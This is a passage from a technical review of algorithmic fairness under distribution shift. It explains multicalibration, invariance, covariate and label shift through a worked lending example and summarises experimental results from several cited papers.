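The fairness guarantee is for multicalibration, which here means that in every domain, the average outcome among people with the same prediction matches that prediction. This guarantee requires further assumptions, including normally distributed features. Multicalibration does not imply any of the three criteria for decisions. For example, if a lender predicts repayment rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three grades, its predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups and both regions, but the two groups' acceptance rates in the new region differ by 0.2.

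The second requirement also rules out covariate shift in the features that the method keeps. For example, the average squared grade in group B is 3.75 in the original region and 2.4 in the new one, so a lender with data on this group from both regions would have to discard the grade.

The simulations used 400 features, five of them unreliable. As the number of source domains rose from 4 to 12, the method's largest error approached that of a model designed to ignore those five features.

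### A bias that every source shares

An experiment by Li and Zhang shows how the method depends on disagreement between sources. They added a frame to images of handwritten digits and made its brightness agree with the correct label in a chosen share of cases. They used two source domains and three target domains, and the table shows the error rate in each target.

| Task, and how often the frame agrees in the two sources | Method | Agrees 80% | Agrees 50% | Agrees 20% |
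|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7: 90% and 60% | Li and Zhang | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| | Ordinary training | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| | Without the frame | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 0 or 6: 90% and 40% | Li and Zhang | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| | Without the frame | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the second task, the frame was a good guide in one source but misleading in the other, and the filter removed it completely. In the first task, the frame was a helpful guide in both sources, and the method barely outperformed ordinary training when the frame was usually wrong. The filter would have detected the difference between 90% and 60% with unlimited data, but with 1,000 images it evidently did not remove the frame completely.

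If the bias is equally strong in all sources, no amount of data from them will reveal it. Suppose a lender has records from ten regions, all with a government scheme that guarantees loans through savings clubs. In each region, and in both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters belong to a club. A rule that accepts only club members has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in all ten regions.

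The target region has no such scheme. Club membership there is unrelated to repayment, and 60% of group A and 20% of group B are members. The true and false positive rates are therefore both 0.6 for group A and both 0.2 for group B, so each gap is 0.4. The source terms in the bound of Pham and colleagues are zero, and the filter of Li and Zhang would not remove membership. Holding out one region at a time as a stand-in for the target would not reveal the problem, because the rule passes every such test.

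Adding source regions would expose the problem only if at least one of them lacked the scheme. For the same reason, dividing existing data into more domains has limited value. When Lian and colleagues divided the same photographs into five age bands instead of two, the gap in the target fell only from 8.8 to 8.1 points. A causal graph can help if the developer knows about the scheme, because they can then draw an arrow from C to club membership and leave that feature out.

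This target violates covariate shift, because the relation between membership and repayment has changed. But a lender can also draw the wrong conclusion from the sources when covariate shift holds. If all ten regions had the original mix of grades, accepting grades 2 and 3 would be perfectly fair in each but would still produce a gap of 0.2 in acceptance rates in the new region.

### Can removing demographic information create bias?

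The methods described so far look for relations that are the same across domains. Much work on fairness also tries to make representations the same across groups, so that nobody can recover a person's sex or race from them. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that matching representations across groups is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

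Of the two kinds of matching described earlier, marginal invariance (Z ⊥ A) matches each group as a whole and gives demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance (Z ⊥ A | Y) matches people with the same outcome across groups and gives equalized odds.

A classifier with marginal invariance must make errors when outcome rates differ between groups. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its outcome rate. So if two groups have the same acceptance rate, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates. For example, if an illness is more common in women, a classifier with marginal invariance must miss some women who have it, flag some healthy men, or both.

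Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the difference in outcome rates, they removed half the positive examples from one group, usually the one with the lower rate. Four of the seven results are below, with accuracy measured by AUC.

| Dataset | Training | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
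| | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| | Marginal | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
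| | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, ordinary training was close to equalized odds, and marginal invariance created a large gap. It also widened the equalized odds gap on three other tabular datasets, including Adult, but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. These results show that removing demographic information can create bias, not that it usually does. None of the methods removed the information completely.

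Class-conditional invariance did better on equalized odds in six of the seven cases, with little loss of accuracy, but it makes predictions less well calibrated within groups. If one group's patients tend to have more severe disease, matching patients across groups also gives the same representation to people with different severity.

Label shift within each group preserves class-conditional invariance and the equalized odds it implies, but not marginal invariance or the demographic parity it implies. In one test, Parikh and colleagues trained on data in which the groups had equal outcome rates, then increased the difference between those rates. The demographic parity gap under marginal invariance rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed at 0.05 or below. Covariate shift can break either kind of invariance because it can change the features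 of people in the same group with the same outcome.

Defenders of invariance can reply that marginal invariance gives people who chose demographic parity what they asked for, and that the resulting gap in error rates is a drawback of that criterion. It is also the only form of invariance that can be applied to an unlabelled target sample. A weaker penalty can also be useful. Parikh and colleagues accept that models often encode more demographic information than they need and may use it as a shortcut. In their experiments, partial matching balanced accuracy and parity better than the strongest setting did.

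The critique also applies less to invariance across domains. The matching step used by Pham and colleagues requires group B's repayers to have the same representations in every region, but not to resemble group A's repayers. The representation can still reflect real differences between the groups, including different repayment rates. Any pressure to equalize the groups comes from a separate fairness penalty, whose strength the developer can choose.

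## Multicalibration, a guarantee for many targets at once

Correct probabilities stay correct on every population with the same repayment rates, whereas every classifier that treats people differently violates demographic parity on some population. A developer who has not seen the target population can therefore aim for accurate probabilities in many groups at once, and wait for target data before making decisions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed this accuracy across groups as a fairness goal in its own right.

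### From calibration to multicalibration

Let p(x) be the predicted probability of a positive outcome, where x may include group membership. The predictor is accurate on average in a group if the group's average prediction is within α of its rate of positive outcomes. It is calibrated in the group if this also holds among members who receive the same prediction. For example, about 30% of the group's loan applicants with a prediction of 0.3 should repay.

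Both requirements are weak when applied to a large group. A lender that predicts 0.425 for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated on that group, but it gives grade 3 applicants, who repay at a rate of 0.8, the same prediction as grade 1 applicants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that a lender might do this because modelling other customers carefully makes it more money.

They therefore apply the requirements to a large collection of overlapping subgroups, for example all those that some combination of four attributes can define. Multiaccuracy means accuracy on average in every subgroup of the collection, and multicalibration means calibration in every one. More generally, a weighting c(x) can replace the subgroup. A predictor is multiaccurate for a class C of weightings if

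|E_src[c(X) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ α for every c in C

A subgroup is the special case in which c is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For multicalibration, c may also depend on the prediction p(X).

A simple algorithm achieves multiaccuracy:

1. Start with any predictor, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search for a subgroup whose average prediction differs from its outcome rate by more than α.
3. Shift all predictions in that subgroup by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
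4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Correcting the predictions for one subgroup can introduce errors in another that overlaps with it. The algorithm still stops, because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall. If every subgroup makes up at least a share γ of the population, each correction reduces the mean squared distance by more than α²γ. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so there can be no more than 1 / (4α²γ) corrections, or 1,000 when α is 0.05 and γ is 0.1.

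For multicalibration, the search also covers sets of people within a subgroup who have similar predictions. For a weighting c, the correction subtracts a multiple of c from the predictions. In practice, the search is often a regression of the current errors on the features, and the fitted pattern becomes the next correction. This resembles boosting, which builds a strong model from many weak ones, and the usual implementation is MCBoost.

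### Why one predictor can serve unseen targets

A density ratio is also a weighting. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used this fact to prepare a predictor for many targets with source data alone. (They write "multicalibration" for what is here called multiaccuracy, which is enough for their result.)

The lender's constant prediction of 0.425 for group B is right on average in the source. In the new region only 32% of the group would repay, so the prediction is too high by 0.105. The lender could have found this error before entering the region. Under the weighting 1.4, 0.8, 0.4, the average error on the source data is

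0.5 × 1.4 × 0.225 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.105

If the class contains both this weighting and the one that counts everyone equally, and α is very small, the algorithm moves the predictions for the three grades from 0.425 to about 0.19, 0.54 and 0.78. These predictions average 0.425 in the source and 0.32 in the new region, and they are close to the true rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

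The general proof is short. If w is the target's density ratio, covariate shift and overlap give

E_trg[p(X) − Y] = E_src[w(X) · (p(X) − Y)]

If w belongs to C, multiaccuracy limits the right side to α. If it does not, take any c in C and split the right side in two:

E_src[w · (p − Y)] = E_src[c · (p − Y)] + E_src[(w − c) · (p − Y)]

The first part is at most α. Since p − Y lies between −1 and 1, the second is at most the average distance between w and c. Therefore

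average error in target ≤ α + min over c in C of E_src|w(X) − c(X)|

Kim and colleagues' theorem bounds the predictor's error by this amount plus the error of an estimate that reweights source outcomes by c. The derivation above shows that the bound holds without the reweighting error. Reweighting by c can be wrong by as much as E_src|w − c|, so the predictor's worst-case error exceeds that of reweighting by only α.

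If the class contained only equal weighting, the extra term for group B would be 0.4, and the bound would be of little use to the lender. But Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that the guarantee can cover a much larger class than the list the algorithm searches, because a predictor that is accurate under several weightings is also accurate under their sums. If the lender checks each of group B's grades separately, the error in the new region is at most (1.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) · α = 2.6α, and a similar limit holds for any other mix of the three grades. Sums of small decision trees can approximate far more complicated ratios.

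The guarantee weakens as the shift grows. Ye and Li's bound is proportional to the root mean square of the weights, which is 1.09 for group B but 7.4 for the earlier case of sixteen features that each shift by half a standard deviation. No weighting of the source can reveal errors for applicants with grade 4, because the source has no such applicants.

### Accuracy without parity

Multicalibration ensures that the lender does not systematically underestimate or overestimate repayment rates in any group that the class can represent, but it does not guarantee demographic parity or equalized odds. The true repayment rates, for example, are multicalibrated for every class, yet the lender's original rule, which accepts everyone with at least an even chance of repaying, is unfair by all three criteria in the new region.

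Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a ten-day weather forecast for two cities. The forecaster gives a daily chance of rain of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second, and it rains on eight of the ten days in the first and two in the second. The forecast was as good as possible, since nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Yet it is unfair under equalized odds, applied to average predictions, because the sunny days in the first city had a higher forecast chance of rain than those in the second. Earlier work had proved that calibration and this version of equalized odds conflict except in degenerate cases.

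The argument is less persuasive for loans if past discrimination makes group B repay less often, because accurate predictions then perpetuate the disadvantage. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree that deliberate correction is sometimes needed and that multicalibration does not fix unfair data.

When the target is unseen, requiring accuracy has one advantage over requiring parity. The true probabilities satisfy every accuracy requirement, so enlarging the class of weightings does not push a classifier towards treating everyone alike, as training for parity over a larger uncertainty set does.

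### Estimating true positive rates once target data arrive

With an unlabelled sample from the new region, the lender can put its predictions in place of the missing outcomes:

estimated TPR(a) = E_trg[Ŷ · p(X) | A = a] / E_trg[p(X) | A = a]

The denominator of the true positive rate requires accuracy under the group's density ratio w. The numerator counts only accepted applicants, so it requires accuracy under w · Ŷ, which for group B is 0, 0.8, 0.4. Accuracy under w alone is not enough, because a lender that predicted 0.32 for everyone in group B would get the denominator right but estimate a true positive rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5625. The estimate is too low because a constant prediction implies that repayers are no more likely than defaulters to be accepted. The predictions 0.19, 0.54 and 0.78 give an estimate of 0.58. If the class included both weightings, the estimate would be within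 about 5α of the truth. The same two weightings are enough for the false positive rate, with 1 − p in place of p.

To cover many targets, groups and decision rules, the class must contain the product of each density ratio with each group and each rule. Ye and Li prove a general version of this result, in which a predictor trained against all these products stays accurate for those groups in every target the ratios describe, with an extra error if the true ratio lies outside the class.

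The lender may also want to choose its cutoff on p later. The rule then depends on the predictions, so the weightings must too. This requires multicalibration instead of multiaccuracy. With multicalibration, the lender could set a separate cutoff for each group to equalize true positive rates in the new region, much as Hardt and colleagues did with labelled data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest combining the two methods this way.

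Reweighting can produce the same estimates, but whoever does it needs the labelled source records and has to fit new weights for each region. Kim and colleagues point out that a research organization could instead publish one predictor, which communities with few resources could apply to their own unlabelled data.

### Mortality and voting

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys from around 1990, both linked to death records. The source had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years. The target had fewer old people, and 17.6% died in the same period. They trained a random forest on the source, corrected it with MCBoost using ridge regression for the search, and compared its estimates with those from propensity scoring, a standard form of density-ratio weighting. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points. The last row averages all twelve groups,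 including those not shown.

| Group in target | True mortality | Source average | Reweighting | Reweighting, separate for each group | Forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
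| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Average of 12 groups | | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The correction halved the forest's average error across groups and did better than reweighting, even though reweighting used the target sample. But the estimate for the oldest group got worse, and the estimate for the youngest was still almost twice the true rate. The study measured only average outcomes, so it does not show how well the predictor would estimate true positive rates.

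A second experiment used 31,319 online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 midterm election, with artificial shifts of increasing strength. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely. The forest corrected by ridge regression had low error and a reasonable variance. When the search used decision trees instead, the error was low for shifts generated by a tree but considerable for shifts generated by a logistic model, so the choice of class matters in practice as well as in the bound.

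Ye and Li found similar results in simulations. When shifts were nonlinear, searches with constant or linear corrections helped little, while trees reduced both bias and prediction error much more. They recommend matching the search to the expected shifts, or using trees if little is known about them. When neither the predictor nor the search had access to group membership, the bias between groups hardly improved.

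### Other kinds of error

*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) replaces p − Y with other measures of error. The same algorithm works if each correction reliably reduces some quantity, as the corrections above reduce the squared distance.

One of their applications limits the error of individual predictions in the target, which can be large even when the average is right. If p* is the true probability, then

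E_trg[(p − p*)²] = E_src[w · (p − p*) · (p − Y)]

The class therefore needs weightings of the form w · (p − q), where some candidate q is close to p*. This is hard to satisfy, because a developer who could list good candidates for the true probabilities would already have solved much of the problem.

Multicalibration can also be used to predict a lower limit that the outcome should exceed with, say, 90% probability in every target the class describes. A lender could use such a limit for the amount a borrower will repay. Adding subgroups to the class extends the guarantee to each of them. However, a useless limit can also satisfy the guarantee, such as one that is minus infinity 90% of the time and plus infinity otherwise. Deng and colleagues proved that if the initial limit is close to the ideal one, the corrections keep it close.

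Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, does not assume covariate shift. For a classifier h and a class F of simpler rules f, shift multiaccuracy error is

max over f in F of (share of target where h and f disagree − error of f on source)

This requires no target outcomes. The error of h in the target is at most this quantity plus λ, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule in F achieves. Measuring λ requires target outcomes, and λ is large when outcomes are hard to predict. For group B, λ is 0.275 + 0.26 = 0.535, about twice the error of the best rule in the new region. The bound also applies only to overall error, not to differences between groups.

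### The cost of a rich class

Adding subgroups requires little extra data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multiaccuracy needs a number of labelled records roughly proportional to log|C| / (α²γ), where |C| is the number of subgroups. Going from a thousand subgroups to a million only doubles this. Greater precision requires much more data, since halving α quadruples the number of records needed. For multicalibration, halving α raises their bound by a factor of 45, because the algorithm chooses which people to check using predictions that already depend on the data.

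They also proved that an existing predictor can be made multicalibrated without raising its mean squared error by more than 6α. With limited data, the increase in error can be more noticeable. In Ye and Li's simulations, dividing people into more groups and prediction ranges improved calibration but could slightly increase the overall error, and too many corrections led to overfitting. Cross-validation was a reliable way to decide when to stop correcting.

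Computation is the harder limit. Checking every subgroup takes time proportional to their number, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no faster method works for every class of subgroups. Stavropoulos gives a lower bound for linear rules with d normally distributed features. To bring shift multiaccuracy error below ε, any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs time that grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε squares the bound.

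Practical searches such as ridge regression avoid this difficulty by dropping the guarantee of finding the worst weighting. In Ye and Li's theory, if a search always finds a weighting at least half as bad as the worst one, the remaining error can be twice as large as with a perfect search. But a user cannot check whether a search meets this condition without knowing the worst weighting.

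## How the methods and their assumptions fare on data

An unlabelled target sample helps a training method only if the method can extract reliable information from it. Havaldar and colleagues compared methods that use such a sample with methods that do not, on the same datasets and under the same shift.

### Four datasets and 50 target records

The four datasets were small. Three were Arrhythmia, Drug, and a reduced version of Adult with 2,213 people and 97 features. The fourth, Communities and Crime, describes 2,185 American communities. The task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime, and the groups are communities with and without a white majority.

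To create a shift, Havaldar and colleagues calculated each record's position z on the first principal component. They drew 40% of the records as the target, with probabilities proportional to exp(10z), and divided the rest into training data (50% of the total) and validation data (10%). In the main experiments, the methods could use 50 unlabelled target records, and every result is an average over 50 runs.

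This shift is very strong. A record is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn next as a record one unit lower on the component, and the component's standard deviation is at least 1. The target therefore consists almost entirely of the 40% of records with the highest values of z. A record 0.3 units below the point where the odds are even has about a 3% chance of being in the target, and one 0.3 units above it is almost certain to be there. The covariate shift assumption holds because selection depends only on the features, but source and target barely overlap.

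The table shows the results on Adult. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women. KLIEP and LSIF estimate density ratios. Havaldar and colleagues here added the Wasserstein penalty from their own method to both.

| Method | Uses target data | Error | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | No | 17.7% | 5.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | No | 18.4% | 3.2 |
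| Mandal and colleagues | No | 22.5% | 6.1 |
| LSIF | Yes | 19.4% | 6.7 |
| KLIEP | Yes | 20.8% | 4.4 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Yes | 33.6% | 11.9 |
| Renormalizing the features | Yes | 63.4% | 11.1 |
| Havaldar and colleagues | Yes | 14.8% | 3.0 |

Only one of the five methods that used target data made fewer errors than an ordinary network trained without it. Mandal and colleagues' method, which is designed to handle any reweighting of the training data, did better than Rezaei and colleagues' on both measures. Renormalizing the features with averages and spreads recalculated on the target sample did worse than guessing.

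Havaldar and colleagues report that, on the Drug data, the variance of the error was 20 to 40 times higher for the reweighting methods KLIEP and LSIF than for their own method. They attribute reweighting's difficulties to the variance of the weights in small samples, but exact weights would have had the same problem, because the few source records near the boundary have to represent the whole target.

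For equalized odds, their method had a gap of 0.075 on Adult, 0.077 on Arrhythmia, 0.328 on Communities and 0.002 on Drug. They report a better trade-off between this gap and error than any rival on all four datasets, though the gap on Communities is still large. The ordinary network had a slightly lower error on Arrhythmia, as did the method of Mandal and colleagues on Communities, but both had larger gaps.

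The Drug result also needs careful interpretation, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap, and minimizing entropy can push a network toward such predictions. The method's error on Drug was 32.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over the 50 runs, compared with 3.5 points on Arrhythmia. The error of a nearly constant classifier would be expected to vary this little on a target that hardly changes between runs. Havaldar and colleagues also describe the gap as about 32 times smaller than LSIF's, but LSIF's gap was only about 0.065.

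### Which part of the method helped

On Adult, Havaldar and colleagues removed the two terms that use target data, matching and entropy, one at a time. Without the entropy term, the error was 23.8%, higher than the ordinary network's, and the equalized odds gap was 0.131. Without the matching term, the error was 15.0% and the gap was 0.091. With both terms, they were 14.8% and 0.075. So the entropy term produced most of the improvement in both accuracy and fairness, even though only the matching term compares groups.

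This is better than the theory suggests, since lowering entropy can reinforce confident mistakes. The network had already learned enough from the source for its confident predictions on this dataset to be mostly right. On Communities, the strength of the term mattered much more. The error was 45.7% with a weight of 1 for every target record and 35.5% when a second network learned the weights.

Approximating the density ratio is probably not why the learned weights succeeded. The method requires the ratio of source to target density to average 1 over the target sample. In a sample of 50 from a target that hardly overlaps with the source, most true ratios are close to 0, so the correct weights would be close to 1 for nearly everyone, as in the unweighted version. The second network may have helped simply by weakening the entropy term.

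Havaldar and colleagues also shifted only one group and split the other at random. In this setting, their method roughly halved the equalized odds gap on Adult and Arrhythmia with similar error. On Communities, the ordinary network and adversarial debiasing did about as well without any target data. When Du and Wu compared two related algorithms, a target sample improved accuracy but not fairness.

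### Why one method did well in one paper and badly in another

Rezaei and colleagues reported that their method had the smallest fairness gap in most of their own tests. Both papers created shifts along the first principal component, but their tests differed in several other ways.

The most obvious possible explanation is the size of the target sample. Rezaei and colleagues used target samples of 40% of each dataset, from about 180 patients for Arrhythmia to about 2,470 defendants for COMPAS. Their method needs the density of both populations at every record, and 50 records are too few to estimate a density well, even on two principal components. But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because when Havaldar and colleagues varied it on Adult, the method improved with more target records but still performed worse than their own.

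The kind of shift probably matters more. In the tests by Rezaei and colleagues, the source covered much of the target. Under the later shift it covered almost none, and in that situation their method moves predictions towards 0.5, apart from an adjustment for each group. This keeps log loss low, but Havaldar and colleagues counted wrong decisions. When most scores are close to 0.5, small errors in the density ratios or the group adjustments determine who is above the cutoff. The method could therefore have worked as its designers intended and still had an error of 33.6%.

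The fairness measure also changed, from equal opportunity to equalized odds. The two papers share only the Drug and Arrhythmia datasets, and the original paper reported that its results on Drug were sensitive to the density estimates. It also used a model much simpler than a neural network.

The later comparison is good evidence against using the method with a tiny sample and almost no overlap, but it is less relevant to a lender with thousands of applications from a region that resembles its old one.

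### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested methods on unseen targets using 100,000 images of faces they had collected in four visual styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority decided the label. The researchers trained each method on three styles, tested it on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test style and three runs.

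The task was to recognize elderly people. The table shows results for six methods in two experiments, one with groups defined by gender and the other by race (Black or not). The gap is the sum of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Gender: accuracy | Gender: gap | Race: accuracy | Race: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 78.9% | 0.143 | 72.3% | 0.169 |
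| EIIL | 76.1% | 0.152 | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 0.154 | 72.8% | 0.177 |
| Pham and colleagues | 81.4% | 0.152 | 73.3% | 0.145 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 0.148 | 74.2% | 0.151 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 82.2% | 0.132 | 74.5% | 0.146 |

EIIL divides the training data into artificial domains and trains a predictor to work in all of them. FVAE and FLAIR are designed to separate information about the group from the rest of the image.

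The methods differ little in fairness. When Lin and colleagues pooled all four styles and split the images at random, five other fairness methods had gender gaps of about 0.07 to 0.09. This suggests that fairness is harder to achieve on an unseen style, but the comparison is rough because the methods were different.

The accuracy figures are a bigger concern. In a separate experiment on the same task without fairness requirements, one method reached 88.2% accuracy while identifying almost no elderly people. A classifier that labeled nobody elderly would therefore be right about 88% of the time and have no gap between groups. Every method in the table was less accurate and had a larger gap. Such a classifier would be useless, so judging these methods requires knowing how many elderly people they identify, as well as their accuracy and fairness gap.

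The covariate shift assumption is plausible for this dataset because the annotators judged age from the image, so the same image should get the same label in either domain. The overlap assumption is the problem, since no sketch in the target looks much like a photograph in the source.

### Two medical shifts

Neither assumption can be relied on in medicine. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined two models that did not stay fair when the data distribution shifted, and tested which parts of the data had changed.

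One test of how the source and target populations differ starts with a causal graph of the task. For each variable, such as age or diagnosis, the source and target records are weighted so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in both. The test then checks whether the variable's weighted average still differs between the two populations. If it does, something about the population affects the variable directly, not only through its causes.

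Schrouff and colleagues trained the first model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 American sites, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

Every distribution tested differed between the Colombian and US data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the US patients. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex. The images also differed, even among people with the same condition, age and sex. For instance, older women with one common kind of skin growth typically had five photographs each in Colombia and three in the United States.

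These findings rule out label shift, which requires the distribution of images for each condition to stay the same. They also make covariate shift unlikely, since it requires the probability of a condition given an image to stay the same. That probability depends on how common the condition is and how typical the image is of it. Both had changed, so the changes would have to cancel exactly.

The other model used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations, but patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than others in the general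 units and better ones in the cardiac units.

Again, several things differed at once between the source and the target: the share of men (50% in the source and 65% in the target), other illnesses, and treatments. But Schrouff and colleagues found no significant change in the probability of a long stay among patients with the same demographics, illnesses and treatments, which is consistent with covariate shift.

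This evidence is weak, though, because the test compares only averages and can miss a difference if the sample is small. Schrouff and colleagues say their tests can point to problems but cannot establish that something has stayed the same. They also think the reason for a patient's admission, which was not among the model's inputs, affects all the other variables. Two patients with similar records may have different prospects if one came for heart surgery and the other after an accident.

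Schrouff and colleagues tried to make this model fair on the source, the general units, by adjusting its predictions until the equalized odds gap between age groups was almost zero there. This made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the largest difference in accuracy between age groups reached 11.4 points. Choosing features from the causal graph, as in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, would not have helped, because no observed variable met the conditions.

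Two cases are too few to show how common such combined shifts are, but they support the view of Barrainkua and colleagues that real populations usually differ in more than one way. Havaldar and colleagues also mention that label shift often accompanies covariate shift. The census study by Chen and colleagues is a partial exception, since the differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift.

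### When only outcome rates change

Equalized odds carries over under label shift within groups, the case Asiaee and Aryan study, because a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same.

Other criteria depend on how many repayers there are. If a group's outcome rate is π, then

acceptance rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

where TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates. The share of accepted people who have a positive outcome is π · TPR divided by this acceptance rate. Predictive parity requires that share to be equal across groups.

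The table applies the lender's original rule to group B. In both shifts, the group's repayment rate falls to 0.32.

| | Source | Label shift within the group | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

If group A does not change, label shift preserves equalized odds but breaks the other criteria. Covariate shift breaks all of them. A lender who chose equalized odds for its robustness would therefore be protected from only one of the two shifts, although both lower the repayment rate by the same amount.

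Asiaee and Aryan confirmed the prediction on synthetic data in 2026. As the groups' outcome rates moved apart, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to more than 0.2. They generated the data to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment does not show how often it holds.

They also tested their repair for demographic parity, which corrects the predicted probabilities for the estimated outcome rates and then sets a threshold for each group. In one synthetic test, the repair reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. Choosing thresholds that equalized acceptance rates, without correcting the probabilities, reduced it to 0.023. The correction added little because acceptance rates can be counted directly. Both repairs raised the equalized odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15.

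On the Adult dataset, resampled to create a moderate shift, the full method lowered the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%.

### What an unlabelled sample can reveal

The lender can check some of its assumptions against applications from the new region. It can see whether group sizes and grades have changed, and whether any applicant has a grade that is missing from the source. When there are many features, it can train a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the classifier is almost always right, the populations barely overlap. In the split that Havaldar and colleagues used, the first principal component alone would be enough to tell whether nearly every record was source or target.

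Unlabelled data can also give evidence against label shift. If label shift holds, the distribution of group B's grades in the new region must be a mixture of the source distributions for its repayers and defaulters. In the source, about 24% of the group's repayers and 70% of its defaulters had grade 1. In the new region, 70% of the whole group has grade 1, which is consistent with label shift only if almost no one repays. The repayment rate that best fits the sample is about 2%, but the true rate is 32%. A lender who saw an estimate of 2% should doubt the label shift assumption before concluding that almost none of the applicants would repay.

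Covariate shift has no such warning sign, because repayment rates within each grade can stay the same whatever the mix of grades. This makes the assumption harder to refute, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds.

If the lender has outcomes from several years or branches, it can look for indirect evidence by checking whether people in the same group with the same grade repaid at the same rate in all of them. Stable rates across ten branches make it more plausible that the rates will hold in an eleventh, but a local recession there could still change them.

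### Choosing a model without outcomes

Developers need to know how well a model performs on the target population both to choose its settings and to evaluate the result. In the method of Havaldar and colleagues, the best weight for the entropy term was 1 on Adult and 0.005 on Communities. The best matching weight varied by a factor of 1,000 across the four datasets. On Adult, raising the matching weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the error from 14.8% to 42.3%.

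They found these values by grid search but do not state which data they used to compare the candidates. Their validation records came from the source side of the split, so ordinary validation would select values that perform well on the source population rather than the target. Rezaei and colleagues had the same difficulty. A published result may therefore be better than a user with no target outcomes could achieve.

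Under covariate shift, a developer can weight the validation errors by the density ratio. For group B, the weights 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 give the correct error for the lender's rule, 0.26. This works because the two regions have the same grades. The reduced Adult data had only about 220 validation records, and very few resembled the target.

Under label shift within groups, Asiaee and Aryan proved that the target error can be calculated from source labels and unlabelled target data. Each group contributes its share of the population multiplied by

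π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

where TPR and FPR come from the source and π is the outcome rate estimated for the target. The developer can use the result to compare models before any target outcomes arrive.

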